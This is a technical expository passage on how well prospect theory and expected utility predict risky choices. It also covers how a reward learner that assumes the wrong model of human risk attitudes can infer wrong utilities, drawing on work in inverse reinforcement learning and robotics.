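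How, then, can prospect theory predict better? Take the common-ratio questions and change the prizes slightly in one of them. A person prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, and prefers a 20% chance of 4,001 to a 25% chance of 3,001. With u(0) = 0, this requires

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) and u(3,001) < 0.8u(4,001).

If utility is unrestricted, the answers are easy to fit. For example, 4,000 and 4,001 can each have a utility of 1, with 0.85 for 3,000 and 0.75 for 3,001, but this person would then prefer 3,000 to 3,001. If utility has to rise with money, the answers still fit with 0.85 for 3,000, 0.851 for 3,001, 1 for 4,000 and 1.07 for 4,001. However, going from 4,000 to 4,001 then adds almost half as much utility as going from 3,001 to 4,000. People don't value money like that, and no smooth utility function of ordinary shape would fit. A concave function can't fit because the step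 from 4,000 to 4,001 has to add more utility than the step from 3,000 to 3,001.

Neural EU has to use one fairly smooth utility function for everybody. Without some smoothness, it could not predict anything about a new problem, because the utility of 4,002 could be any number. The contest therefore tests expected utility together with smoothness, shared utilities and the logit rule, and its result counts against the combination. Lim and Strzalecki ask how a model could distinguish expected utility from its rivals if its training data cannot. The extra assumptions make the distinction possible. The result is a fair basis for choosing a model for prediction, since engineers need those assumptions anyway, but it is weak evidence that any individual violated the independence axiom.

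Differences between people make the evidence weaker still. Lim and Strzalecki prove a similar result for choice frequencies, showing that when prizes are drawn at random, a mixture of utility functions can reproduce any set of frequencies. Some of prospect theory's small advantage may therefore come from averaging over people who each follow expected utility. To detect violations of expected utility, experimenters have to deliberately reuse the same prizes, as Allais did.

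### Separating a good theory from a flexible one

A theory can fit the data because it describes people well or because it could have fitted almost any data. In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a correction, which Hey describes. It subtracts the share of all possible answer patterns that fit the theory from the share of observed patterns that fit it. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio questions, two of the four possible patterns fit expected utility. At least 45% of people gave the Allais pattern, which does not fit, so expected utility scores at most 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. With randomly drawn lotteries and unrestricted utilities, every possible pattern fits expected utility, so it scores exactly zero.

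Hey objects that this measure treats all misses alike. Suppose a theory allows only two patterns in ten questions, choosing the left option every time or choosing the right option every time. Someone who chooses right nine times and left once then counts against the theory as much as someone who alternates.

Drew Fudenberg and co-authors have developed two measures that avoid this problem. Completeness compares a theory's prediction error with that of a naive baseline and that of the best possible predictor:

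completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

The lowest possible error is above zero because people facing the same problem give different answers. Restrictiveness measures how badly the theory fits artificial data. The researchers generate many datasets that obey only basic rules, such as a preference for more money, fit the theory to each, and divide its average error by that of the baseline. A score near 1 means the theory rules out most of what could have happened, and a score near 0 means it can fit nearly anything. A theory that scores high on both measures has captured something specific about people.

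When Fudenberg and his co-authors applied these measures to the sure amounts that people find as good as two-outcome lotteries, CPT was about 95% complete. But even with only a few parameters, it also fitted much of the invented data well, so part of its success comes from its flexibility.

The figures in Hong and colleagues' table allow a rough calculation of completeness for choices13k. The two problems reproduced in the primer have squared standard errors of about 0.010 and 0.008. If the rest of the dataset is similar, even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.009. Expected value is then about 58% complete, the expected-utility formula 67%, the formula with Prelec's weighting function 72%, and the best formula 75%. Two problems are too few to estimate the lowest possible error reliably, but the gap between expected utility and prospect theory is about five points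 for any plausible estimate. Roughly a quarter of the predictable variation would be left for richer models to explain, and some of that comes from careless participants.

More flexible models need more data. Peterson and colleagues needed about a fifth of their problems, or nearly 2,000, to learn a weighting function that beat the standard formulas, and their unconstrained network needed more. A reward learner that models one person at a time will rarely have a tenth as many answers, so a restrictive formula with a few parameters is likely to predict better than a network, even if it is wrong in some details. If the learner can pool many people's answers, it can start from such a formula and use the data to correct it, as the winners of CPC18 did with BEAST.

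## What goes wrong when the learner assumes expected utility and the person does not follow it?

The contests between models measured how well each one predicts people's choices. A reward learner has a harder task, because another system will use the utilities it infers and may face lotteries quite different from those in the questions. A learner that wrongly assumes expected utility can fit every answer exactly and still infer the wrong utilities.

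### A perfect fit with the wrong utilities

Suppose a person's utility is proportional to money, and the person weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's function with γ = 0.61. An analyst asks what sure amount is as good as a 5%, 50% or 90% chance of 100. The person weights these chances at 0.132, 0.421 and 0.712, so the answers are 13.2, 42.1 and 71.2.

An expected-utility learner that sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 infers that u(13.2) = 0.05, u(42.1) = 0.5 and u(71.2) = 0.9. This S-shaped curve fits all three answers, but it implies that going from 13.2 to 42.1 matters nine times as much to the person as going from 0 to 13.2, when it actually matters 2.2 times as much.

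The mistake shows up when the prize changes.

| Lottery | Sure amount the person finds as good | Sure amount the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 100 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 50% chance of 100 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 90% chance of 100 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 10% chance of 42.1 | 7.8 | 13.2 |

In the bottom row, the learner multiplies 0.1 by u(42.1) and gets 0.05, which is its utility for 13.2. The person multiplies 42.1 by w(0.1) = 0.186 and gets 7.8. The learner values the lottery too highly because it attributes the person's probability weighting to their utility for money. A system that used the learned utilities would give up a sure 13.2 for a 20% chance of 42.1, because it would calculate that the gamble has twice the expected utility. The person would refuse unless the chance were at least 29%.

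Asking about more chances of winning 100 would not expose the problem, because the learner can fit the answer for any chance p by setting u(100w(p)) = p. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't choose as the learner assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be their real one. A question with a different prize would expose the problem. If the person says that a 10% chance of 42.1 is worth 7.8, the learner needs u(7.8) = 0.05, but it has already assigned that utility to 13.2.

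The direction of the error depends on the probabilities in the questions. Suppose this person thinks a robot bumping into an empty trolley is as bad as a 100-second delay, regards delays as bad in proportion to their length, and weights losses with the same function. To avoid a 1% risk of a bump, they would accept a delay of up to 5.5 seconds. An expected-utility learner would infer that a bump is as bad as a 550-second delay. Its robot would wait up to 110 seconds to avoid a 20% risk, although the person would wait only 26. If the question had used a 90% risk, the learner would infer that a bump is as bad as a 79-second delay. Its robot would wait at most 0.8 seconds to avoid a 1% risk, about a seventh of what the person would accept.

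### A robot with simulated teachers

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features of each outcome, including progress towards the goal, clearance from pedestrians and collisions. The 50 outcomes form the action's lottery in that scene.

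A simulated teacher then chose between pairs of actions by the logit rule. One teacher followed expected utility, with utility a weighted sum of the features. Two others followed CPT, one with parameters based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates and one with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. On each teacher's choices, Tung and colleagues trained an expected-utility learner and a CPT learner, which had to estimate the CPT parameters as well as the feature weights. They then measured regret on new scenes, meaning how much worse the learner's chosen action is than the teacher's, according to the teacher's values. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

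The expected-utility learner had lower regret than the CPT learner when the teacher followed expected utility. For both CPT teachers, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more choices, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

No people took part, and the CPT teachers chose exactly as the CPT learner assumed, so the experiment shows what a learner gains from the right model if people fit that model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of probability weighting, because the CPT teachers had curved value functions and loss aversion too, while the expected-utility learner was limited to a linear weighted sum. Expected utility allows curved utilities, and a learner that used them might have done better.

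Tung and colleagues suggest that the CPT learner can separate what the teacher values from the teacher's attitude to risk. Regret doesn't test this directly, because a learner with the wrong feature weights and the wrong CPT parameters can still choose good actions if the errors offset each other. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would be a better test. The lotteries also exclude probabilities between zero and 2%, because 50 runs cannot produce them, and people's probability weighting is most extreme in that range.

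### Which mistakes leave the reward intact?

Most theory about wrong models of people comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of a harmless mistake. Let R* be the person's true reward and g the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The learner assumes a different rule, f. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R_H for which

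f(R_H) = g(R*).

The learner's model, f, is robust to the mistake if the reward the learner infers, R_H, is equivalent to the person's true reward, R*, whatever R* is. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can produce any behaviour that g, the person's actual decision process, can produce.

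In the worked example, learning fails because R_H exists but is not equivalent to R*. With the Allais choices, no R_H exists if the learner treats the answers as exact, so the engineer can at least tell that something is wrong.

Skalse and Abate work out when a learner with a wrong model of how people choose can still rank policies correctly. It cannot if it wrongly assumes that people always choose optimally. If it assumes the Boltzmann rule (the logit rule applied to actions), it can do so only if nothing but the value of the noise parameter β is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a similar model, a wrong noise parameter only rescales the reward. The scale can still matter when engineers weigh the reward against a fixed penalty, as they do when training language models.

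A learner that needs only the best policy can use the Boltzmann model even when the person departs much further from it, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other.

Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory and risk aversion to future work, but their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If probability weighting leads someone to most often choose an action with a lower expected reward than another available action, that person does not meet the conditions, and the learner will get the best policy wrong for some rewards. The theorem does not show how often this happens or how serious the error is.

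In a choice between a sure amount and a 5% chance of 100, the person in the worked example behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who thinks the chance is 13.2%, so Skalse and Abate's results on false beliefs are also relevant. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the probabilities behind someone's behaviour, nobody can guarantee that the error in the reward will be below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal chances. Adding a million to the reward for A and subtracting a million from the reward for B leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so the learner cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes this change. But if the chance of A is really 50.1%, the change adds 2,000 to the action's value.

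This result is less worrying for a learner that asks about lotteries, because it depends on the learner seeing each action with only one set of probabilities. An experimenter can work out the utilities of outcomes by offering them with many different probabilities. The result also does not apply directly to rank-dependent utility, because there an outcome's weight depends on the person's values and so is not a fixed false belief. Skalse and Abate prove an equally severe result for errors about how much people discount the future, but it concerns patience rather than risk.

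### Can a nearly correct model give a very wrong reward?

No model of people will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of observed behaviour with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is far from the learned one. This person departs from the learner's model only at the exact actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to do.

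They also prove a more hopeful result. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ those of the learned one. Then, averaged over datasets,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the learner's model predicts from the true reward. KL divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. If c is above zero for both the person and the model, halving the model error halves the bound.

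The theorem is not restricted to particular biases, so it would cover a person who follows CPT if the curvature condition held. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan work out the bound only for false beliefs about how the world responds and for short-sightedness. Their condition also fails for the standard learner when more than one utility is unknown, because it requires curvature in every direction for each action separately, and a single choice between two lotteries gives information about only one combination of utilities. A version that averaged the curvature over many varied questions might avoid this problem.

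The model error in this bound depends on how well the learner's model predicts the person's answers using the person's true utility, so an engineer cannot infer it from how well the learner fits the data. In the worked example, the learner fits all three answers with an S-shaped utility, but it would get all three wrong with the person's true, linear utility.

In the study's simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person. One simulated person underestimated how often they would slip off course, and so walked past lava to reach a goal when a smaller reward was closer and safer. This looks like a taste for risk but comes from a false belief. The study also modelled the behaviour of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and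 crash before reaching the pad. As the learner's model moved closer to their behaviour, the reward error fell. This is encouraging, but the players' errors were in controlling the spacecraft, so the result doesn't show whether the same holds for attitudes to known probabilities.

Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters but lead to very different behaviour, that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. The second objection is weaker for well-chosen lotteries, because choices between them can identify the utilities.

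### Simulated biases closer to risk attitudes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't know a real person's true reward. The Boltzmann learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

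Three of the biases in the study concern risk. The "prospect bias" compresses large rewards and makes losses count for more, without changing probabilities. In a single choice, someone with this bias still follows expected utility with a curved utility function. The optimism bias multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(ωv), where v is the outcome's value and ω is the strength of the optimism, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In a single choice, this is the same as weighted utility, which does not assume the independence axiom. The "illusion of control" bias raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to one. If n is below 1, rare outcomes get extra weight simply because they are rare. With n = 0.1, one of the strengths tested, a person treats a 5% chance of winning as 43%. The weight does not depend on an outcome's rank, so this form of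 probability weighting differs from the one in CPT.

A learner that knows the bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In one simulation, two rewards lie near a hole in the ice. A rational person steers away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one it is. Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit from every bias they tested except prospect bias, for at least one strength of each.

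In many cases, a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. The same is true in the worked example. If the learner assumes γ = 0.7 instead of 0.61 and draws straight lines between the utilities it has measured, it values the 10% chance of 42.1 at 9.3, which is much closer to the person's 7.8 than the 13.2 it gets by assuming expected utility.

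### Can the learner protect itself without knowing the bias?

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary between comparisons, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. This should help if the learner also has plenty of unbiased answers. It would not help in the worked example, because the S-shaped curve fits all three answers exactly, however the engineer weights them.

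Another approach is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest across all the rewards that fit the data, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This protects against ambiguity, but only if the true reward is in that set. In the worked example, every utility function in the learner's set has u(13.2) = 0.05, while the person's true value is 0.132. An engineer could add the utilities that would fit under plausible forms of probability weighting, though this would make the learner's decisions more cautious.

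A person's utility function can be ambiguous even when the learner's model is correct. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) accounts for risk attitudes and proves that behaviour in a single environment can leave the utility function badly underdetermined. A policy that is nearly optimal under one utility function that fits the behaviour can be much worse under another.

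A learner could instead infer the reward and the bias together. Skalse and Abate report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that if such a learner favours simple explanations, some of the simple ones available will always be badly wrong. In the worked example, a curved utility without probability weighting fits the three answers as well as the true combination of linear utility and probability weighting. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests adding tasks where the reward is already known. For risk, an experimenter might measure probability weighting with small sums of money, whose utility is probably close to linear, and then hold it fixed while learning about medical outcomes. This assumes that people weight probabilities in the same way for both.

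### When a flexible learner mistakes noise for a risk attitude

A learner that allows for probability weighting can also find it where none exists. Suppose a person with linear utility, who treats probabilities correctly, is asked what sure amount is worth the same as a given chance of 100. One time in five, they give a random answer between 0 and 100. Their average answers for a 5%, 50% and 90% chance are 14, 50 and 82. They seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones because a random answer is usually too high for a 5% chance and too low for a 90% chance.

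Tversky and Kahneman's function fits these averages best when γ is about 0.75. If the learner applied this fit to the trolley, the robot would wait about 3 seconds to avoid a 1% risk of a bump, although this person would wait only 1 second. In this case the engineer could avoid the error by fitting median answers instead of averages, because four answers in five are exactly right.

Even without careless answers, an unnecessary parameter makes the other estimates less precise. Suppose someone follows expected utility, with u(40) = 0.4 and u(100) = 1, and answers by the logit rule. They choose between a sure 40 and a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of 100, with each question asked equally often. If γ falls slightly below 1, by δ, the weight on a chance p rises by

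δ × p(1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/p).

This is 0.178δ at 30%, 0.097δ at 40% and zero at 50%. A lower γ therefore makes most of the gambles look better, and a higher utility for 40 largely cancels the effect. The learner has trouble telling these two changes apart, so errors in its estimate of γ cause errors in its estimate of u(40). With a large sample and a known β, it needs about 2.6 times as many answers as an expected-utility learner to estimate u(40) as accurately.

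Tung and colleagues blame "unnecessary flexibility" for the CPT learner's higher regret with the expected-utility teacher. This is plausible, since their learner had to estimate several extra parameters. More answers would reduce this extra regret, but they would not correct an expected-utility learner's mistake about a person who weights probabilities. An engineer can limit the extra regret by penalising values of γ far from 1, so that the learner infers probability weighting only when the answers give strong evidence for it.

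## How have reward-learning systems modelled human attitudes to risk?

Most systems that infer what people want from their behaviour assume that people maximise their average reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this assumption as common to economics and machine learning. The largest published application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. A traveller heading to an airport might choose a road that is slower on average but rarely jams. A system that models only average reward has to attribute that choice to something else, perhaps a dislike of the faster road's hills.

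A few researchers have built reward-learning systems that also estimate the person's attitude to risk. Some of these systems learn how the person treats probabilities, others learn how the person values gains and losses, and others learn a utility function for the total reward.

### Learning a risk measure from driving

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, model a driver with a coherent risk measure. This is a function ρ that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and obeys four axioms:

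- If one plan costs at least as much as another in every case, its ρ is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed cost raises ρ by that cost.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- The ρ of two combined costs is never more than the sum of their separate values.

A 1999 theorem by Artzner and co-authors shows that every such measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ qᵢzᵢ,

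where zᵢ is the cost in case i and P is a set of probability distributions. The person acts as if any distribution in P might be the true one, and judges each plan by the distribution that makes it look worst. If P contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If P contains every distribution, the person considers only the worst case.

A coherent risk measure can produce the Allais pattern. Suppose someone thinks each stated probability could be wrong by up to half its size in either direction, and values each gamble by the worst case. A 20% chance of nothing might then be 30%, so an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.7 × 4,000 = 2,800, and the person prefers a sure 3,000. But they prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, because the chances might be only 10% and 12.5%, which makes the gambles worth 400 and 375. They would also refuse a coin flip that wins 110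 or loses 100, but would risk 1,000 on a coin flip for a prize above 3,000, so Rabin's puzzle does not arise.

Choices between losses are harder to fit. The same person values an 80% chance of losing 4,000 at −3,600 and so accepts a sure loss of 3,000 instead, whereas 92% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the gamble. A coherent measure rules out such risk seeking whenever P includes the true probabilities, because it then never values a gamble above its average outcome.

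Its advantage is that it also covers unknown probabilities, which drivers usually face. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether the $10 prize is for red or for black. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices. But if P lets the unknown urn's share of red balls range from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $4, compared with $5 for the known urn.

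### How an action reveals the set of probabilities

For example, the learner can infer P from the gap a driver leaves behind another car. The ideal gap is one car length if the car in front keeps going and six if it brakes, and the penalty for any other gap is the square of the error. If the chance of braking were q, the best gap would be 1 + 5q. A driver who leaves three lengths incurs a penalty of 9 if the car in front brakes and 4 if it doesn't. This gap is best when q is 40%, with an average penalty of 6. If P had included a higher chance of braking, the driver would have left more room, so the learner can discard every distribution in which the chance of braking is above 40%.

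The learner cannot infer the lowest chance of braking in P from this gap. It needs other situations, such as one in which the driver loses more if the leader keeps going. Singh and colleagues solve a linear program for each observed action to find which distributions to discard. In a simulation with three possible events, about 20 observations brought the estimated set close to the true one. They prove that with unlimited data and suitably curved costs, the estimated set predicts the person's actions exactly.

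The learner usually doesn't know the costs either, so the data constrain the products of probabilities and cost weights, and the learner has to separate the two afterwards. In a simulation with 200 observations, the estimated cost weights clustered near the true ones, but the method does not guarantee this.

### Ten drivers and an erratic leader

Singh and colleagues tested a version of the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car kept going, sped up, slowed down (30% chance each) or changed lanes (10% chance). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another as a test.

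Since drivers plan several steps ahead, the researchers replaced the linear programs with a logit model, which estimated P and the cost weights together but without the earlier guarantees. They compared this risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the leader's true probabilities. Some participants stayed close behind the leader, while others kept well back and often slowed in advance. The risk-sensitive model predicted the participants' driving more accurately, especially when a collision was possible. For one very cautious participant, who stayed about six car lengths back, its prediction errors were about 22% smaller on average.

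The fitted set for this participant gave the leader a 50 to 85% chance of slowing down, although the true chance was 30%. Because the set excludes the true probability, it implies that the driver would underestimate the average cost of some plans, which caution alone would not explain. If a plan cost 1 whenever the leader did not slow down, its true average cost would be 0.7, but this driver would put it at no more than 0.5. The participant may have had a false belief about the leader after a minute of practice. The risk-neutral model had to use the true probabilities, so the comparison cannot separate false beliefs from risk aversion. A risk-neutral model with freely estimated probabilities would have been a better baseline.

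The distinction matters when a system acts on the result. Telling the driver how often the leader really brakes should change their behaviour if they were mistaken about it, but not if they dislike the risk.

### Loss aversion in a learning agent

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take their value function from prospect theory. They model a person as a Q-learning agent, which keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every step, the agent compares what happened with what it expected:

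y = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − Q.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction of the prediction error y to Q. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent first passes y through a value function v that can be steeper for losses than for gains. When it is, the agent is averse to disappointing surprises, even if it never loses money.

Once learning settles, and with the acceptance level at zero as in their experiments, each Q satisfies

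E[v(Y − Q)] = 0,

where Y is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose v is a straight line on each side of zero and 2.25 times as steep for losses. For a single choice, this is the equation for Gul's disappointment aversion, with δ = 1.25 and utility equal to money. An 80% chance of 4,000 has a Q of 2,560, so the agent takes a sure 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 has a Q of 400 and a 25% chance of 3,000 has a Q of 387, so the agent switches and shows the Allais pattern.

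For any v, the equation is linear in the probabilities once Q is fixed, so the agent's indifference lines in a single choice are straight. The agent therefore obeys betweenness, an axiom that people often violate. The model also leaves out prospect theory's probability weighting, which Tung and colleagues' CPT learner includes. In an earlier version, *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) note that their framework can represent distorted probabilities when there are only two possible events.

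Because v applies at every step, the value of a gamble depends on how many steps it takes to resolve. Ignoring discounting, the agent above values a 25% chance of 100 at 12.9 if the gamble resolves in one step. If it must win two 50% gambles in a row, it values the same chance at 9.5, because v gives extra weight to a bad result at each step. An engineer who divides the same behaviour into shorter steps would therefore infer a different degree of loss aversion. The driving model has a similar problem because it applies its risk measure at each stage of the driver's plan.

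To fit v, the learner assumes that the agent chooses actions by the logit rule applied to Q. It calculates how each Q changes with the parameters of v, and uses gradient descent to make the observed actions more likely. The usual prospect-theory function has an infinite slope at zero when its exponent is below 1, which causes problems for this method. Ratliff and Mazumdar alter the function slightly to keep the slope finite, which makes learning faster and more reliable.

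The method was tested on simulated agents in a grid world, where each move goes in the intended direction 93% of the time. The learner was given 1,000 recorded paths per agent, along with the rewards, the amount of noise and the reference point, and it recovered value functions that reproduced each agent's most likely path. The tests measured how well the learned behaviour matched the agent's, so they do not show that the learner found the right degree of loss aversion. In another test, the learner fitted the wrong type of value function and still did well, but the two types had nearly the same shape.

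The 2017 version includes a more realistic example, in which passengers decide whether to take a ride. The prices and travel times come from a ride-sharing company's data.

### Robots that expect their partners to avoid risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) tested CPT with people working alongside robots. The robot predicts what its human partner will do and plans accordingly. The standard learner, also called the noisily rational model, predicts that most people will prefer an 80% chance of $130 to a sure $100, because the gamble pays $104 on average. CPT can predict that they will take the $100.

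In one user study by Kwon and co-authors, a driver decided whether to stop at a traffic light that might turn red. In another, a person and a robot stacked cups together, and the person could choose a stable tower or a more efficient one that might fall. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predicted people's suboptimal choices better than the noisily rational model did, and the researchers report that using CPT made the collaboration safer and more efficient.

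This is more direct evidence of practical value than a grid world can give, because real people benefited from the robot's predictions. But predicting what a partner will do is easier than learning what the partner values. The researchers set the rewards in these tasks, so the robot only had to learn how people respond to risk. If the rewards were unknown, the robot could confuse a person's strong dislike of fallen towers with an overestimate of how often towers fall.

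### Utility over the total reward

Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a person who takes a series of actions and cares about the total reward at the end. The person chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step and U is an increasing utility function. If the actions have certain effects, U makes no difference, because the policy with the highest total also has the highest utility.

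In this model, the best action can depend on how much the person has already earned. Suppose U is the square root of the total, and the last choice is between a sure 50 and a 40% chance of 150. Someone who has earned nothing compares √50 = 7.07 with 0.4 × √150 = 4.90 and takes the sure amount. Someone who has already earned 1,000 compares √1,050 = 32.40 with 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000 = 32.54 and takes the gamble. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a person always behaves the same way in the same situation, so they would treat this switch as noise.

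To calculate the best policy, a program includes the total reward so far in its description of the situation. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid.

They assume that the learner knows the reward for each step and only has to learn U. This suits tasks in which the reward is money, but a reward learner usually also has to learn what the person values. They leave learning both to future work.

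The model also assumes expected utility over total reward, so no utility function U can fit someone who shows the Allais pattern in one-off choices. Even if extended to losses, the model could not fit the typical answers to Kahneman and Tversky's two questions in which people first receive either 1,000 or 2,000, because the possible totals are the same in both questions.

### Why one environment is not enough

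If someone takes a sure 50 over an even chance of 100 or nothing, and their utility function U is scaled so that U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, a learner can infer only that U(50) is at least 0.5. Values of 0.55 and 0.9 both fit, but in a new environment where the chance of 100 is 70%, someone with the first value would take the gamble and someone with the second would take the sure 50. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utility functions that fit the same behaviour can imply different choices when either the probabilities or the rewards change. They also prove that knowing someone's best policies in every possible environment would determine U completely. In practice, each new environment rules out some of the remaining utility functions.

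They give two algorithms for working with the functions that remain. CATY-UL checks a proposed U by estimating how much expected utility the person's behaviour gives up compared with the best policy for that U. It accepts U if the total shortfall across environments is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a U that fits:

1. Start with any increasing utility function.
2. Find the best policy for it in each environment.
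3. Raise the utility of totals that the person reaches more often than this policy does, and lower the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often.
4. Adjust the result so that utility never falls as the total rises and is never too steep, then repeat from step 2.

The final answer is the average of the utility functions from all the rounds. With enough data and rounds, the person's behaviour is nearly optimal under this average, though it need not be the person's real utility function.

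### What fifteen people did

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their lab what they would do in a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could collect the pay for their level, collect double with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level, or give up the pay for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The questions varied the level, the step and the money earned so far. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on their earnings, which supports a model that includes past earnings over one that leaves them out.

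But each person answered more than 30 questions, many of which differed only in the amount earned. Some of the ten may have been inconsistent, as people often are when they face the same risky choice twice. Repeating a few questions exactly would have shown how often this happened.

The researchers also calculated what share of the best possible expected utility each person's policy gave up under several utility functions. The table shows the averages next to the figures for an imaginary policy that always earns 72% of the best possible total, with no risk in either case.

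| Utility of the total | Average share given up by participants | Share given up by the riskless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 13% | 15% |
| Proportional to money | 28% | 28% |
| Square | 45% | 48% |

The averages are weak evidence about these people's attitudes to risk. The square root seems to fit best, which suggests risk aversion, but the riskless policy gives nearly the same figures. Taking a square root shrinks any percentage shortfall and squaring enlarges it, whether or not risk is involved.

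For each of eight sure amounts, participants also stated what chance of winning €5,000 they considered equally good, which gave each of them a personal utility function. Under these functions, their policies fell 22% short of the best possible utility on average, a larger shortfall than under the square-root utility function. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their single-choice utilities to a five-step problem, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Probability weighting could also have distorted the personal utility functions, since the method for measuring them assumes expected utility.

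### What Kahneman–Tversky Optimization borrows from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and co-authors introduced in 2024, trains language models on responses that people have marked as good or bad. Unlike the standard method and preference games, it doesn't need comparisons between responses. Ethayarajh and co-authors report that it matches or beats training on comparisons for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

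For each response, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the new model than under the original one. It compares r with a reference point z, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original overall. The value of the response is

λ_D σ(β(r − z)) if people marked it as good, and λ_U σ(β(z − r)) if they marked it as bad.

Training raises the average value, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. As in prospect theory, value depends on a reference point, and the curve flattens for large gains and losses. When β(r − z) is 5, for example, the slope is about 1/38 of the slope at the reference point, so training barely changes the probability of that response. This can help if someone mislabelled the response.

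Despite its name, KTO does not learn anyone's attitude to risk, because its labels come from people judging texts rather than choosing between lotteries. Its gains and losses are changes in the model's probability of writing a text, and the person who labelled the text never experiences them. KTO has no probability weighting function, and engineers choose λ_D and λ_U themselves, often to balance unequal numbers of good and bad examples. KTO training therefore gives no information about whether a user would accept a 1% chance of a harmful answer in return for more useful answers the rest of the time. KTO's success is evidence that its loss function is useful for training, but not that prospect theory describes the people who supplied the labels.

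### The difference between a cautious policy and a model of a cautious person

Engineers can also make a system avoid risk by choosing how cautious it should be, without learning anything about a person's attitude. Singh and colleagues list earlier methods that train a policy to limit the variance of its reward or to meet a target with high probability. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Sapana Chaudhary and co-authors, 2024) uses CVaR to reduce rare but very toxic outputs.

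A system that models a person's caution may act less cautiously itself. For example, a self-driving car that correctly predicts that the driver behind will keep well back and brake early can safely change lanes in a smaller gap. It would have to wait for a larger one if it wrongly assumed that everyone was risk-neutral.

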